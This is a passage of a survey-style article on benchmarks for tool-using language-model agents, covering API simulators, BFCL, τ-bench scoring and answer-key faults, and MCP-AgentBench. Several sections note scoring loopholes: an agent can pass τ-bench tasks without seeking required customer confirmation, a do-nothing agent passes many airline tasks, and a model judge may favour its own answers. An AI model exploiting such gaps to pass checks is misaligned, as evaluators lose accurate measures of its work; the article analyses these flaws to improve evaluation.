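An open simulator that anyone can keep would address the last problem. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one, called MirrorAPI, from Qwen2.5, an open model with seven billion parameters. They called working RapidAPI endpoints up to 200 times each and trained the model on about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses from more than 7,000 APIs, including some synthetic pairs they added. They kept around 10,000 failed calls with missing or invalid arguments so that MirrorAPI could learn to reject bad requests. The GPT-4 simulator's instructions had discouraged it from rejecting them.

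The team measured how closely simulated responses match real ones using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences two texts share. On APIs it had trained on, MirrorAPI scored between 74 and 86, while GPT-4o scored between 10 and 15. On successful calls to unfamiliar APIs, MirrorAPI's score dropped to 36, compared with 13 for GPT-4o.

The same team ran three agent models on 158 new requests with real APIs and with two simulators, MirrorAPI and GPT-4o. The agents' scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with real APIs, while their scores with GPT-4o were clearly lower. This test is more useful than asking people which response looks real, because it checks whether the simulator changes the benchmark's results. But it only covers requests for which the real APIs were working.

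When the team put a version of MirrorAPI into StableToolBench, scores fell sharply and the benefit of the search nearly vanished. The clearest example is ToolLLaMA, which was tested in both rounds. Its step-by-step score fell from 33.9% in 2024 to 22.8%, and its score with the search fell from 46.6% to 22.9%. GPT-4o's published averages are 32.0% step by step and 30.9% with the search, although its group scores with the search average slightly over 32%.

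Guo and colleagues suggest that the search helps less when fewer APIs fail, because the agent has less reason to go back and try another. If so, in 2023 the search was largely working around broken endpoints. But the search also helped on the 2024 server, which had replaced failing APIs too. The judge also changed, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, so the simulator may not be the only cause. The team acknowledges that MirrorAPI does not reproduce connection failures, which an agent must handle in practice.

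Simulating tools that change a system's state is harder. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current state of a system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the resulting state. When the call changed nothing, the models were right almost every time. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in 22% of cases when the call had to change one or two things, 8.5% with three to six changes, and 4% with seven or more. The whole predicted state had to match exactly, and some states included values such as clock times that a model may have no way to predict, but even allowing for this strict scoring, using a language model to simulate a booking system is risky.

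### Use in 2025 and 2026

Simulated tools now matter more for training agents than they ever did for testing them. *CM2* (2026) calls simulation by language models the dominant approach in reinforcement learning for tool use, because real APIs take so much work to maintain. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, trained agents without access to real APIs. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), one model with eight billion parameters supplies the whole environment, including the tasks, the user, the tools and the judge. An agent can learn something false from a mistake in such a simulator, and the training includes no real API responses that would correct it.

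*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the missing failures with a simulator that adds network errors and rate limits, which are caps on how often a program may call a service. The simulator covers 50,011 tool interfaces and combines fixed rules, a cache and a model trained on 241,949 real exchanges. A four-billion-parameter model trained in this simulator had a higher average success rate on ToolBench and API-Bank than systems using GPT-4.1.

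Researchers now often use StableToolBench to compare ways of training small models. *ParaTool* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) stores what a model needs to know about each tool in a small set of extra parameters, so the prompt need not include the documentation. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B passed 69.6% of the 765 tasks, compared with 56.1% when it used only the documentation and had no special training. Qwen2.5 7B passed 76.0% with the method.

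That last figure is 24 points above GPT-4o's score in the MirrorAPI tests. The two papers ran the same benchmark with different setups, so the gap doesn't show that the small Llama model is better with tools. Comparisons within each paper can still be informative, because every method is tested with the same server and judge.

Researchers also still report scores on the original ToolBench for much newer models. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does so for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its method checks a tool's requirements before each call and the result afterwards, which raised GPT-5.2's pass rate to between 85% and 93% on the three groups of tasks. With the 2023 search method, GPT-5.2 passed 70.0% of I1 tasks, 75.3% of I2 and 63.8% of I3. The original GPT-4, tested in 2023, averaged 66.2%, 78.5% and 71.0% on the same groups. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, yet it scored lower on I2 and I3.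 The endpoints had changed in the meantime, and the judge probably had too, so the comparison is very weak evidence about either model.

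## Later general benchmarks: the Berkeley leaderboard and τ-bench

ToolBench's scores are hard to interpret because its endpoints break and a language model grades whether each attempt passes. Papers on MCP benchmarks often use two later general benchmarks for comparison, and these largely avoid both problems. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mostly compares a model's calls with an answer key. τ-bench (tau-bench) inspects a database after the agent has talked to a simulated customer.

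### How BFCL checks a call

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from functions and prompts that experts and users supplied. A group at UC Berkeley created the test to measure models it had trained to call functions, according to a joint announcement with Salesforce.

Many of the tasks with a single request run no tool at all. A program parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a representation of the function name, the arguments and their values that ignores details such as spacing. It then compares the tree with an answer key, which lists the acceptable values for each argument. For the Lisbon forecast the key might be:

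```
function: get_forecast
city:     ["Lisbon", "Lisbon, Portugal"]
date:     ["2027-05-15"]
```

A call passes even if it gives the date before the city. A call with "Lisboa" fails because that spelling isn't on the list of accepted values, although a real forecast service might accept it. The method works for thousands of functions because it doesn't require a working service behind each one. API-Bank's team had to program every tool before they could test a call to it.

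The list format is ambiguous when the correct value is itself a list. *Switchcraft* (2026) gives the example of a function that finds the common elements of several lists of numbers. The model's output matches the answer key exactly, but the format doesn't show whether the key is one list of lists or several alternative answers.

For other tasks, the harness runs the call to see whether it works. Some of these calls go to outside services, and NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type* notes that the researcher needs access keys for them. Results on these tasks can change when the services change, as happened with ToolBench.

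BFCL also tests whether a model avoids calling tools that are irrelevant to a request. In one task, a user asks about traffic laws in Texas, and the model has a tool called `lawsuit_search`, which can't answer the question. A response passes if it contains no call, even if it is otherwise useless. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports that one fine-tuned model called the tool anyway. It made this kind of mistake on 17 of 240 such tasks, and two other models did so on 11 and 6.

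### Tasks with several turns

The third version of BFCL added conversations in which the model uses programmed services, such as a virtual file system. Lei and colleagues count 76 simulated tools in it, with up to 37 shown to the model in one task, compared with eight in API-Bank. After each turn, a program compares both the state of the service and the model's response with a reference. The model must pass both checks on every turn to pass the task, according to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026). A file that the model deletes by mistake is still missing on the next turn, whereas API-Bank's easier parts replaced a model's mistakes with the correct calls before the next test.

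The user's messages don't react to the model. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025), which builds on the 200 basic tasks of this kind, describes the dialogue history as structured and the set of tools as fixed. In *SABER* (2025), Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon object that such preset content can't represent users who leave things out or change their minds. The objection is fair for the basic tasks, but harder versions withhold a parameter or a function, according to EvalScope's *BFCL v3*.

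The current version, BFCL v4, dates from July 2025. UC Berkeley's *Gorilla* lists three additions: multi-step web searches in which the agent must recover from errors, tasks in which the agent manages a memory, and a test of how sensitive a model is to changes in format. The ReAct runs in MCP-AgentBench showed that format can matter a great deal.

*Forethought* (2026) reviewed failed runs on BFCL v4's multi-turn tasks and found that the benchmark sometimes marks acceptable runs as failures. Three annotators spent about 89 hours on the review. Some models had reached the right state by another valid route, some had done harmless setup missing from the reference, and some had lost the point over formatting. The annotators still counted unrequested actions with real side effects as failures. The paper gives no count of corrections per system, so it shows that the errors exist but not how common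 they are. Because the annotators looked only at failures, their corrections could only raise scores.

### τ-bench: a customer, a policy and a database

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* at Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. In the benchmark, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. It has tools that read and change a database, and a written policy it must follow. A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer from an instruction the agent can't see.

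In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to look up the order, work out both amounts, tell her what they are, and return the bottle, which saves more.

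The score for a run is

reward = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the annotators specified. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes.

This works only if each task has one correct final database. If an instruction doesn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose a different one on each run, which changes the final database. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked every task that it rarely or never passed.

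The tools enforce some of the policy. For example, the agent gets an error if it enters a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself. The airline's baggage allowance varies with membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass a τ-bench task without following the policy. For example, the agent is supposed to get the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but the final database is the same if it doesn't ask.

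The scoring rule also affects what researchers conclude about agents. Cuadron and colleagues counted how many more or fewer calls each run made than a successful reference run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing call that changes the database cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for calls that only look something up. They conclude that agents need safeguards mainly when they are about to change something. That advice is sensible, but the result partly follows from the benchmark's design, because an unnecessary lookup can't alter the database that determines the score.

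### Pass^k and repeated runs

A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that *k* independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If every task succeeds 80% of the time, then

pass^4 = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. In this example pass@4 is 99.8%.

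The figure for pass^4 changes if some tasks are harder than others, even when the average stays at 80%:

| Success rates of the tasks | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task 80% | 80% | 41% | 17% |
| Half the tasks 100%, half 60% | 80% | 56% | 51% |
| Four fifths of the tasks 100%, one fifth 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

As *k*, the number of runs that must all succeed, rises, only tasks with uncertain results contribute less to pass^k. Tasks that always succeed still count in full, and tasks that always fail contribute nothing at any *k*. For a given average success rate, pass^k is therefore lowest when all tasks are equally hard, in which case it equals the average raised to the power *k*. GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks in 2024, so its pass^8 would have been about 2% if all tasks had been equally hard for it. Its actual pass^8 was about 25%, so it must have passed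 many tasks almost every time.

To estimate pass^k from *n* runs of a task, of which *c* passed, Yao and colleagues calculate

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With six passes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 21%. Raising the observed 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, which is too high on average.

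### τ²-bench: the customer has tools too

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has 30 tools for checking and changing a mock phone. For example, a customer whose phone has no signal may have to turn off airplane mode themselves, because the support agent can't.

The method of creating tasks also changed. A program combined small problems into 2,285 tasks and confirmed that each task stays unsolved until the whole solution has run. Each small problem consists of functions that cause a fault, functions that fix it, and functions that check the result. The published test uses 114 of the tasks. This method avoids handwritten answer keys, which later proved to be a weakness of the original benchmark.

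GPT-4.1 passed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. When the agent controlled the customer's phone itself, the telecom score was 18 points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of guiding another person. But in those runs the agent also received a ticket that summarized the problem and the criteria for success, which may explain part of the gain.

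The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Annotators found customer errors that made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom. If these rates are typical, even a perfect agent would pass only about 87% of airline runs. Such errors also lower pass^k, so an agent can score as unreliable because the simulated customer was inconsistent.

### Wrong answer keys and free passes

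*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for studying reliability because the database check removes subjectivity from scoring. The check does remove it, but the accuracy of the scores still depends on how well the annotators specified the final database.

Some of τ-bench's answer keys are wrong. Cuadron and colleagues describe a retail task whose key requires the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, the key requires the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and the customer wants neither. An agent that follows the policy therefore fails both tasks. Cuadron and colleagues corrected such errors in a new version, τ-Bench Verified.

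Other tasks are too easy to pass. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. GPT-4o had scored about 35% on the airline tasks in 2024, slightly below the do-nothing agent.

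The database check catches wrong changes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) corrupted a single database change in a recorded run that had passed, and the score fell from 1 to 0. The paper also notes that τ-bench's code includes four ways of connecting a model to the tools. One ends the run if the model writes a badly formed call, while another lets it continue, so two teams can get different scores for the same model on the same tasks.

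Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* now carries a warning that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or wording. The top agent on its list scored 58.8% on all 50 tasks, so it must have passed some of the faulty ones, because the other 26 make up only 52% of the total. Princeton uses those 26 for its main results. Dropping the faulty tasks is quick, but a score of 80% on 26 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points. Cuadron and colleagues instead repaired the faulty tasks and kept the full range.

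Sierra has since adopted many outside corrections, particularly from Amazon's work on τ²-bench, and some from Anthropic. These corrections change expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the scoring, so earlier and later scores are not comparable.

Audits of this kind are becoming more systematic. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers of several benchmarks on attempts they had deliberately spoiled. For τ²-bench, they removed the last database change from an agent's run and recorded whether the checker still passed it. They found defects in the official checkers of six benchmarks.

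### Scores in 2026

Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes a comparison of text and voice agents on customer-service tasks. Text agents score about 85% with reasoning and about 54% without it. Voice agents score between 31% and 51% with clean audio, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions.

A score of 85% leaves little room to separate the best text agents, especially if the simulated customer still spoils some conversations. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* marks the benchmark as saturated.

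The new banking domain was much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) replaced the short policy with 698 documents. To resolve a disputed payment, the agent may have to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. It also has to find many of its tools in the documents and unlock them before calling them. When the benchmark was released, GPT-5.2 did best, passing about 25% of the tasks. When Sierra supplied exactly the documents needed, the best result was 40%, so poor search explains only some of the failures. Newer models have probably scored higher since March.

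Checking a database can still separate strong models if the tasks are hard enough. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of check on 323 tasks in imitations of three Tencent products. The best of 11 models, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8%, and every model succeeded in all three runs on fewer than 60% of tasks. The team keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

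BFCL's simpler tasks have become less useful for comparing models. Patil and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best models already excelled at single-turn calls, while memory and long tasks remained difficult. Even three fine-tuned models ignored unhelpful tools at least 93% of the time when they had to. They differed more on requests that needed several calls, where one made the wrong number of calls in 36% of cases and another in 5.5%, so these requests are still useful for comparing training methods.

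### What changed after API-Bank and ToolBench

BFCL added tasks in which the model should not call any tool, and conversations in which its earlier mistakes affect later turns. τ-bench added a customer the agent has to question, rules that can forbid what the customer wants, and a measure of consistency over repeated runs. Both benchmarks score mostly with programs instead of a model judge like ToolBench's, although people still have to write the correct answers those programs use.

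Both benchmarks still come with their own tasks and scoring rules, along with nearly all the tools and the code that runs them, apart from the outside services that some BFCL tasks use. The customer in τ-bench may word a request differently on each run, but the underlying problem stays the same. Even in the banking domain, where the agent has to find its tools, Sierra wrote the documents that describe them. The limits on the agent depend on the harness, and researchers have some choice there. For example, they can connect a model to τ-bench in four ways.

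## The view that agents on a standard protocol need their own benchmarks

An agent that uses MCP, unlike one tested on BFCL or τ-bench, may have to work with servers that follow the same rules but come from many unrelated developers. Guo and colleagues, who built MCP-AgentBench, argue in a March 2026 paper at the AI conference AAAI that such agents need their own benchmark. They credit API-Bank and ToolBench with helping researchers measure general agent skills, but object that neither was designed to measure how well an agent works within a standard protocol.

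### How MCP is supposed to differ

Before MCP, developers mostly used function calling, which gives the model a list of separate functions. Guo and colleagues name three ways MCP differs from function calling.

First, an MCP server groups related tools and may keep state between calls. In the Lisbon example, the tour company's server might hold a place after one call, then release it after ten minutes unless the agent makes a second call to confirm. To use such a server well, the agent has to understand how the server's tools affect one another.

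Guo and colleagues also argue that MCP standardizes feedback. Every server returns a tool's result as a list of content items, with a flag for whether the call failed. In the MCP specification's weather example, the list contains one piece of text. They expect this format to give agents "richer, more actionable" responses than a function's bare return value.

The last difference is that an application can discover tools while it is running. The model may therefore receive tools that the application's developer has never seen. A server can notify clients that its list of tools has changed. If the tour company adds a cancellation tool on Friday, an assistant could use it on Saturday without new code in the application.

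Guo and colleagues conclude that benchmarks not designed for a protocol can't accurately measure agents that use one. They add that BFCL's rankings sometimes conflict with users' experience of the models.

Two of these differences are optional features that many servers never use. Guo and colleagues write that a server is "potentially managing context or state" and that MCP "is envisioned to support" more dynamic discovery. A forecast server with one tool that never changes is an ordinary MCP server, and from the model's side it looks much like a function.

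A list of differences also isn't enough to support the conclusion, because a test can predict performance in a setting its designers never considered. Showing that the older benchmarks don't predict performance over MCP would require evidence that models rank or fail differently when they reach tools that way. MCP-AgentBench runs every model over MCP, so its own scores can't provide that evidence.

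### Other complaints about the older tests

Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCP-101*, object to fixed tool definitions and mock environments. They argue that an agent using MCP has to find tools for itself and cope with results that change from hour to hour, so they test agents on live servers and run a reference agent at the same time. However, they choose the servers in advance, so the agent has to pick the right tools but doesn't have to find the servers. Each agent gets a pool of 15 servers with between 76 and 125 tools, because a larger pool could exceed the limits that model providers set.

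Lei and colleagues, who built MCPVerse, are more concerned about the number of tools. In older benchmarks the model sees a few dozen tools at most, often after a retrieval program has narrowed the choice, so the test can't measure whether the model could choose from a large collection on its own. Lei and colleagues count at most 17 tools per task in ToolBench. MCPVerse can show a model all 552 of its tools at once, with definitions that take up more than 147,000 tokens. MCP made it much easier to collect that many working tools, but a benchmark could show a model 552 tools without using MCP.

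The complaint about mock tools doesn't apply to the original ToolBench, whose harness called live web services. Lei and colleagues nevertheless list it as having no executable tools, and Yin and colleagues cite it among benchmarks that mostly use mock environments.

In *MCPAgentBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a complaint closer to that of Guo and colleagues, which is that API-Bank and ToolBench had no common protocol and no guarantee that calls would run. But they consider live servers a weakness in a benchmark, because an outage at another company can change the scores. They collected definitions of more than 20,000 MCP tools, chose 141, and rebuilt each one as a simulated server with a single tool. The definitions are real, but a language model wrote substitute code to run behind them, which experts then corrected.

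These teams all want new benchmarks for MCP, but their reasons partly conflict. Yin and colleagues want to use live services, while Liu and colleagues want to avoid them. "Realistic" can mean quite different things in this debate, since ToolBench used live services with no shared protocol and MCPAgentBench uses MCP but no live services. A low score on a live MCP benchmark could come from the protocol, the number of tools, unreliable services or harder tasks.

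Newer papers have widened the argument further. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) calls for new evaluation methods partly because traditional tests, in its view, leave out two skills: handling unfamiliar tool definitions and recovering from failed calls. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) focuses less on the protocol than on scoring. It criticizes benchmarks that check only the final answer or the list of tools called, and instead scores the effects of an agent's actions on 750 tasks across 121 live servers. The strongest of 24 models solved only about half the tasks when all three attempts had to succeed, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. Scoring by effects is a good idea, but it doesn't depend on MCP, and τ-bench was already doing it in 2024 by checking a database.

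### How the queries and reference answers came about

Once Guo and colleagues had chosen the 33 servers for MCP-AgentBench, they produced the 600 queries, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing much of the drafting:

1. Claude receives a set of servers and a category, such as a sequence of calls across several servers. It picks the tools and invents a user, a situation and a goal that those tools can meet.
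2. Claude then plays that user and writes the request, without mentioning any tools.
3. People check the request.
4. A model attempts each query five times, and another model judges the attempts. If fewer than 20% pass, which with five attempts means none, an expert works out why. The expert then rewrites the query, corrects the model's answer or writes a new one.

A query for the Lisbon trip might ask which day of the weekend looks drier and which walking tours run that day. Most of the real queries are longer, typically 800 to 1,000 characters, because each has to include every detail the agent needs.

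MCP-AgentBench's queries, like ToolBench's requests, are based on the available tools, so those tools can always meet them. Users of a deployed assistant will also ask for things that none of its servers can do, and the benchmark doesn't test how an agent handles such requests.

### The judge's rule

The judge is OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort. An answer must contain specific outside data, meet the user's main need and give possible values. Guo and colleagues tell the judge that values different from the reference do not make an answer worse, and give the example of a user who asks for the time, where "3:12 AM" is sufficient.

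This leniency makes sense for data that changes, such as a forecast, but an agent that wrote "rain from 10 am, 16 °C" without checking the forecast could also pass. The same rule covers facts that don't change, so a plausible but wrong distance between two cities might pass too.

Three experts checked the judge on 60 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge agreed with the majority of the experts on 55 of them, or 91.7%. Guo and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

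κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The published κ is 0.734, so *P*ₑ must be about 0.69. Chance agreement would be that high only if about four fifths of the answers received the same verdict. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only about half of the full benchmark. A random sample of 60 would almost never be that uneven, so either the sample was unusual or one of the published figures is wrong.

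The judge, o3-mini, was also one of the ten models under test, and it may have favoured its own answers. The experts' check couldn't have detected this because it covered only Claude's answers.

### The results

These are the pass rates over all 600 queries:

| Model | ReAct | Built-in tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 64.7% | 40.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.2% | – |
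| DeepSeek V3 | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| o3-mini | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | could not run |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | could not run |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 30.7% |

For a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 4 points on all 600 queries and about 10 points on the 100 queries in one category. The difference between two models' overall scores has a margin of error of up to 6 points if their results are independent. Several neighbouring models in the table are therefore too close to rank.

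Guo and colleagues highlight the success of open models. Alibaba's Qwen3, using ReAct, had the highest score in the benchmark, 6.7 points above the best proprietary result, which is probably more than chance. But with built-in tool calling, Qwen3 came second to last. Most of the drop came from queries that involve several servers, where its pass rate fell from 57% to 17%, compared with a fall from 72% to 63% on single-server queries. Guo and colleagues explain that the model often failed to write a tool call when it needed one, so the harness treated its text as the final answer and ended the run.

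The method also matters for models whose averages hardly change. On queries that need one call with several servers available, o3-mini scored 48% with ReAct and 66% with built-in calling. On queries that need independent calls to several servers, it scored 50% with ReAct and 33% with built-in calling. Both differences are larger than chance would normally produce.

MCP doesn't specify how a model writes its calls. The model provider and the application's developer decide that between them. The largest swing in the results, Qwen3's 24.5 points, therefore comes from a part of the system that the protocol doesn't cover. This is awkward for the paper's argument that the protocol makes a new benchmark necessary, but it is a good reason to publish the harness with the scores.

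With built-in calling, Claude 4 Sonnet used about 140,000 tokens per query, almost four times as many as o3-mini, and scored 8 points higher.

### Why the Gemini models could not read the tool definitions

The paper's strongest evidence that MCP differs from older interfaces is the failed attempt to run Google's Gemini models with built-in tool calling. Guo and colleagues don't say which part of the tool descriptions caused the failure, but the documentation for LangChain, a library for building AI applications, describes a likely mechanism.

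MCP servers describe their arguments in JSON Schema, while Gemini's function calling used a subset of a related notation called OpenAPI. The argument format of a forecast tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "city": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["city"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `additionalProperties` line forbids arguments that the definition doesn't list. It is valid JSON Schema, but Gemini's parser had no field for it and rejected the entire request, including all the other tools. The error message didn't identify the tool at fault. If an application sends the model 128 tools from a dozen servers, one such line is enough to make the whole request fail.

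In November 2025, after the MCP-AgentBench tests, Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced wider support for JSON Schema, including `additionalProperties`. But Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* still says that function calling supports only part of the OpenAPI notation, and that very large or deeply nested definitions may fail in one of its modes.

Developers have met similar problems outside benchmarks. A user called roromedia reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected a tool from an MCP server for Drupal, a system for managing websites. The maintainers couldn't reproduce the fault, but another user had found Gemini's command-line program stricter than other clients and had to remove extra fields from the tool definitions. The problem isn't limited to Google. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) describes a request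 from LibreChat, a chat application, that failed because an MCP tool's description was too long, at more than 1,200 characters.

A study of bug reports suggests that such mismatches account for a large share of the faults in MCP software. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classified 407 resolved reports and found that faults cluster where components connect. About 32% involved the configuration of servers and their tools, and 29% involved the configuration of servers and their host applications.

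The older benchmarks could easily miss faults like these. A team that writes its own tool definitions can keep to features that every model accepts, but with MCP, someone outside the team writes the definition and the client passes it on almost unchanged.

But these faults are in the software around the model. LangChain's remedy is a short function that deletes the unsupported lines before they reach Gemini. Gemini may then add arguments that the server doesn't expect, but this is a small drawback. Because the remedy requires no improvement in the model, the failure shows very little about whether Gemini can choose tools or plan a sequence of calls. It doesn't affect any score in MCP-AgentBench either, because Guo and colleagues excluded the failed runs instead of counting them as failures. A company choosing a model for its MCP servers would have wanted to know about the incompatibility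 more than about a few points of pass rate.

### Which of the claimed differences the benchmark measures

MCP-AgentBench has no stateful servers. API-Bank and τ-bench have tools that can change databases, so in this respect they are closer to MCP as Guo and colleagues describe it.

The protocol has since moved away from keeping state in the connection. In announcing the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) advised developers who need state to have a tool return an explicit identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. API-Bank's login tokens work similarly. A server can still hold state, but the model now refers to it through ordinary arguments.

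MCP-AgentBench also mostly leaves out tool discovery. Its harness collects the tool definitions and gives the model a list that doesn't change during the run. For queries that involve several servers, Guo and colleagues kept this list close to 128 tools, a limit that also appears in Google Cloud's *Function calling reference*. Google recommends keeping only 10 to 20 tools active at a time and selecting them according to the conversation. An application that follows this advice has to decide which tools to show the model, and the benchmark doesn't test that decision.

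The benchmark does test whether a model can choose from a long list of tools written by strangers. The clearest comparison is between queries that need just one call. In one category the query concerns a single server, and a server has about six tools on average. In the other, the model has to find the right tool among those of several servers. With built-in calling, the pass rates were:

| Model | One server | Several servers |
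|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 63% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 69% |
| o3-mini | 64% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 59% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 68% | 20% |

With 100 queries in each category, differences smaller than about 13 points could plausibly be due to chance. Only GPT-4o and Qwen3 clearly did worse with several servers. The categories contain different queries, so the comparison isn't controlled, but choosing from a long list doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty for most of these models.

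Claude 4 Sonnet even did better with several servers than with one. Guo and colleagues suggest that it tends to answer simple questions from memory but has to use tools for harder ones. Across all the categories, however, its advantage with several servers is under 5 points, which could be due to chance.

Of the three differences, the benchmark fully includes only standardized feedback. Every result reaches the agent in MCP's format, through a program called mcprouter that hides the remaining differences between servers. But the benchmark has no version of the same tasks in another format, so its scores can't show whether standardization helps. MCP also standardizes only the format of a result, and a server's developer still decides what the text contains. Developers surveyed for *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* said the fault they met most often was in the handling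 of tool responses. Guo and colleagues kept only stable servers that return text, which probably removed many of the responses that cause trouble.

MCP-AgentBench reports four recurring kinds of error: the agent misreads the query, answers from memory instead of calling a tool, leaves out part of the answer, or invents information. All four can occur with any tool interface, and API-Bank had already reported in 2023 that some models answered from memory. MCP-AgentBench also gives the agent only one message from the user, so it can't test how the agent responds when the user changes their mind.

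Guo and colleagues left out stateful servers to keep results reproducible, and they describe the restriction as suited to initial evaluations. They excluded images and other non-text results because these are hard to score. Both reasons are sensible, especially after ToolBench's troubles with changing services. A team might have to build a copy that it can reset in order to include a stateful server that runs on another company's systems.

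## The view that general benchmarks already test the skill that matters

A language model reads a tool's name, description and argument format, writes a call and reads the result. It never handles the protocol itself. If reading and writing in this way is all the model does, a test with ordinary functions measures the same skill as a test with MCP servers, and benchmarks such as API-Bank, ToolBench, BFCL and τ-bench may already cover it. Guo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by looking at how servers differ from functions. The case against them depends on which of those differences remain in what the model sees.

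### One tool, defined twice

Suppose a developer offers the Lisbon forecast tool twice, once as a plain function in Anthropic's format and once through an MCP server. The last column of this table applies to a client like the one in the Model Context Protocol tutorial.

| Part | Plain function | Entry from an MCP server | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `get_forecast` | `get_forecast` | Yes |
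| Description | "Daily forecast for a city" | The same text | Yes |
| Arguments | `input_schema`, with `city` and `date` | `inputSchema`, with the same two arguments | Yes |
| Display title | None | "Weather forecast" | No |
| Icon | None | Address of an image | No |
| Format of the result | None | `outputSchema`, with `rain` and `temperature` | No |
| Notes on behaviour | None | Optional `annotations` | No |

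In the three rows that reach the model, the only difference is the spelling of `inputSchema`, which the client changes before passing the definition on. The title and icon are for display to people.

The call and the result look the same too. *Code Mode*, a post by Varda and Pai for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a weather request that goes through an MCP server. The model writes the tool's name and arguments between two special markers, as it learned to do in training. Only the application deals with MCP, and the model receives the result between another pair of markers.

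In *Understanding MCP and Context Engineering for LLMs*, a writer called gethackteam says more bluntly that "your LLM does not need to understand MCP". *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) compares MCP to the Language Server Protocol, which lets one code-checking program work in many editors. MCP likewise separates a tool's code from the model that calls it.

Model providers' formats may differ from each other more than the two columns in the table do. *ToolRegistry* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google define functions differently enough that a library needs separate code for each. It also reports that the same service handled about a third as many requests through an MCP server as through an ordinary web API. This difference affects the cost of running the server, but not the text the model reads.

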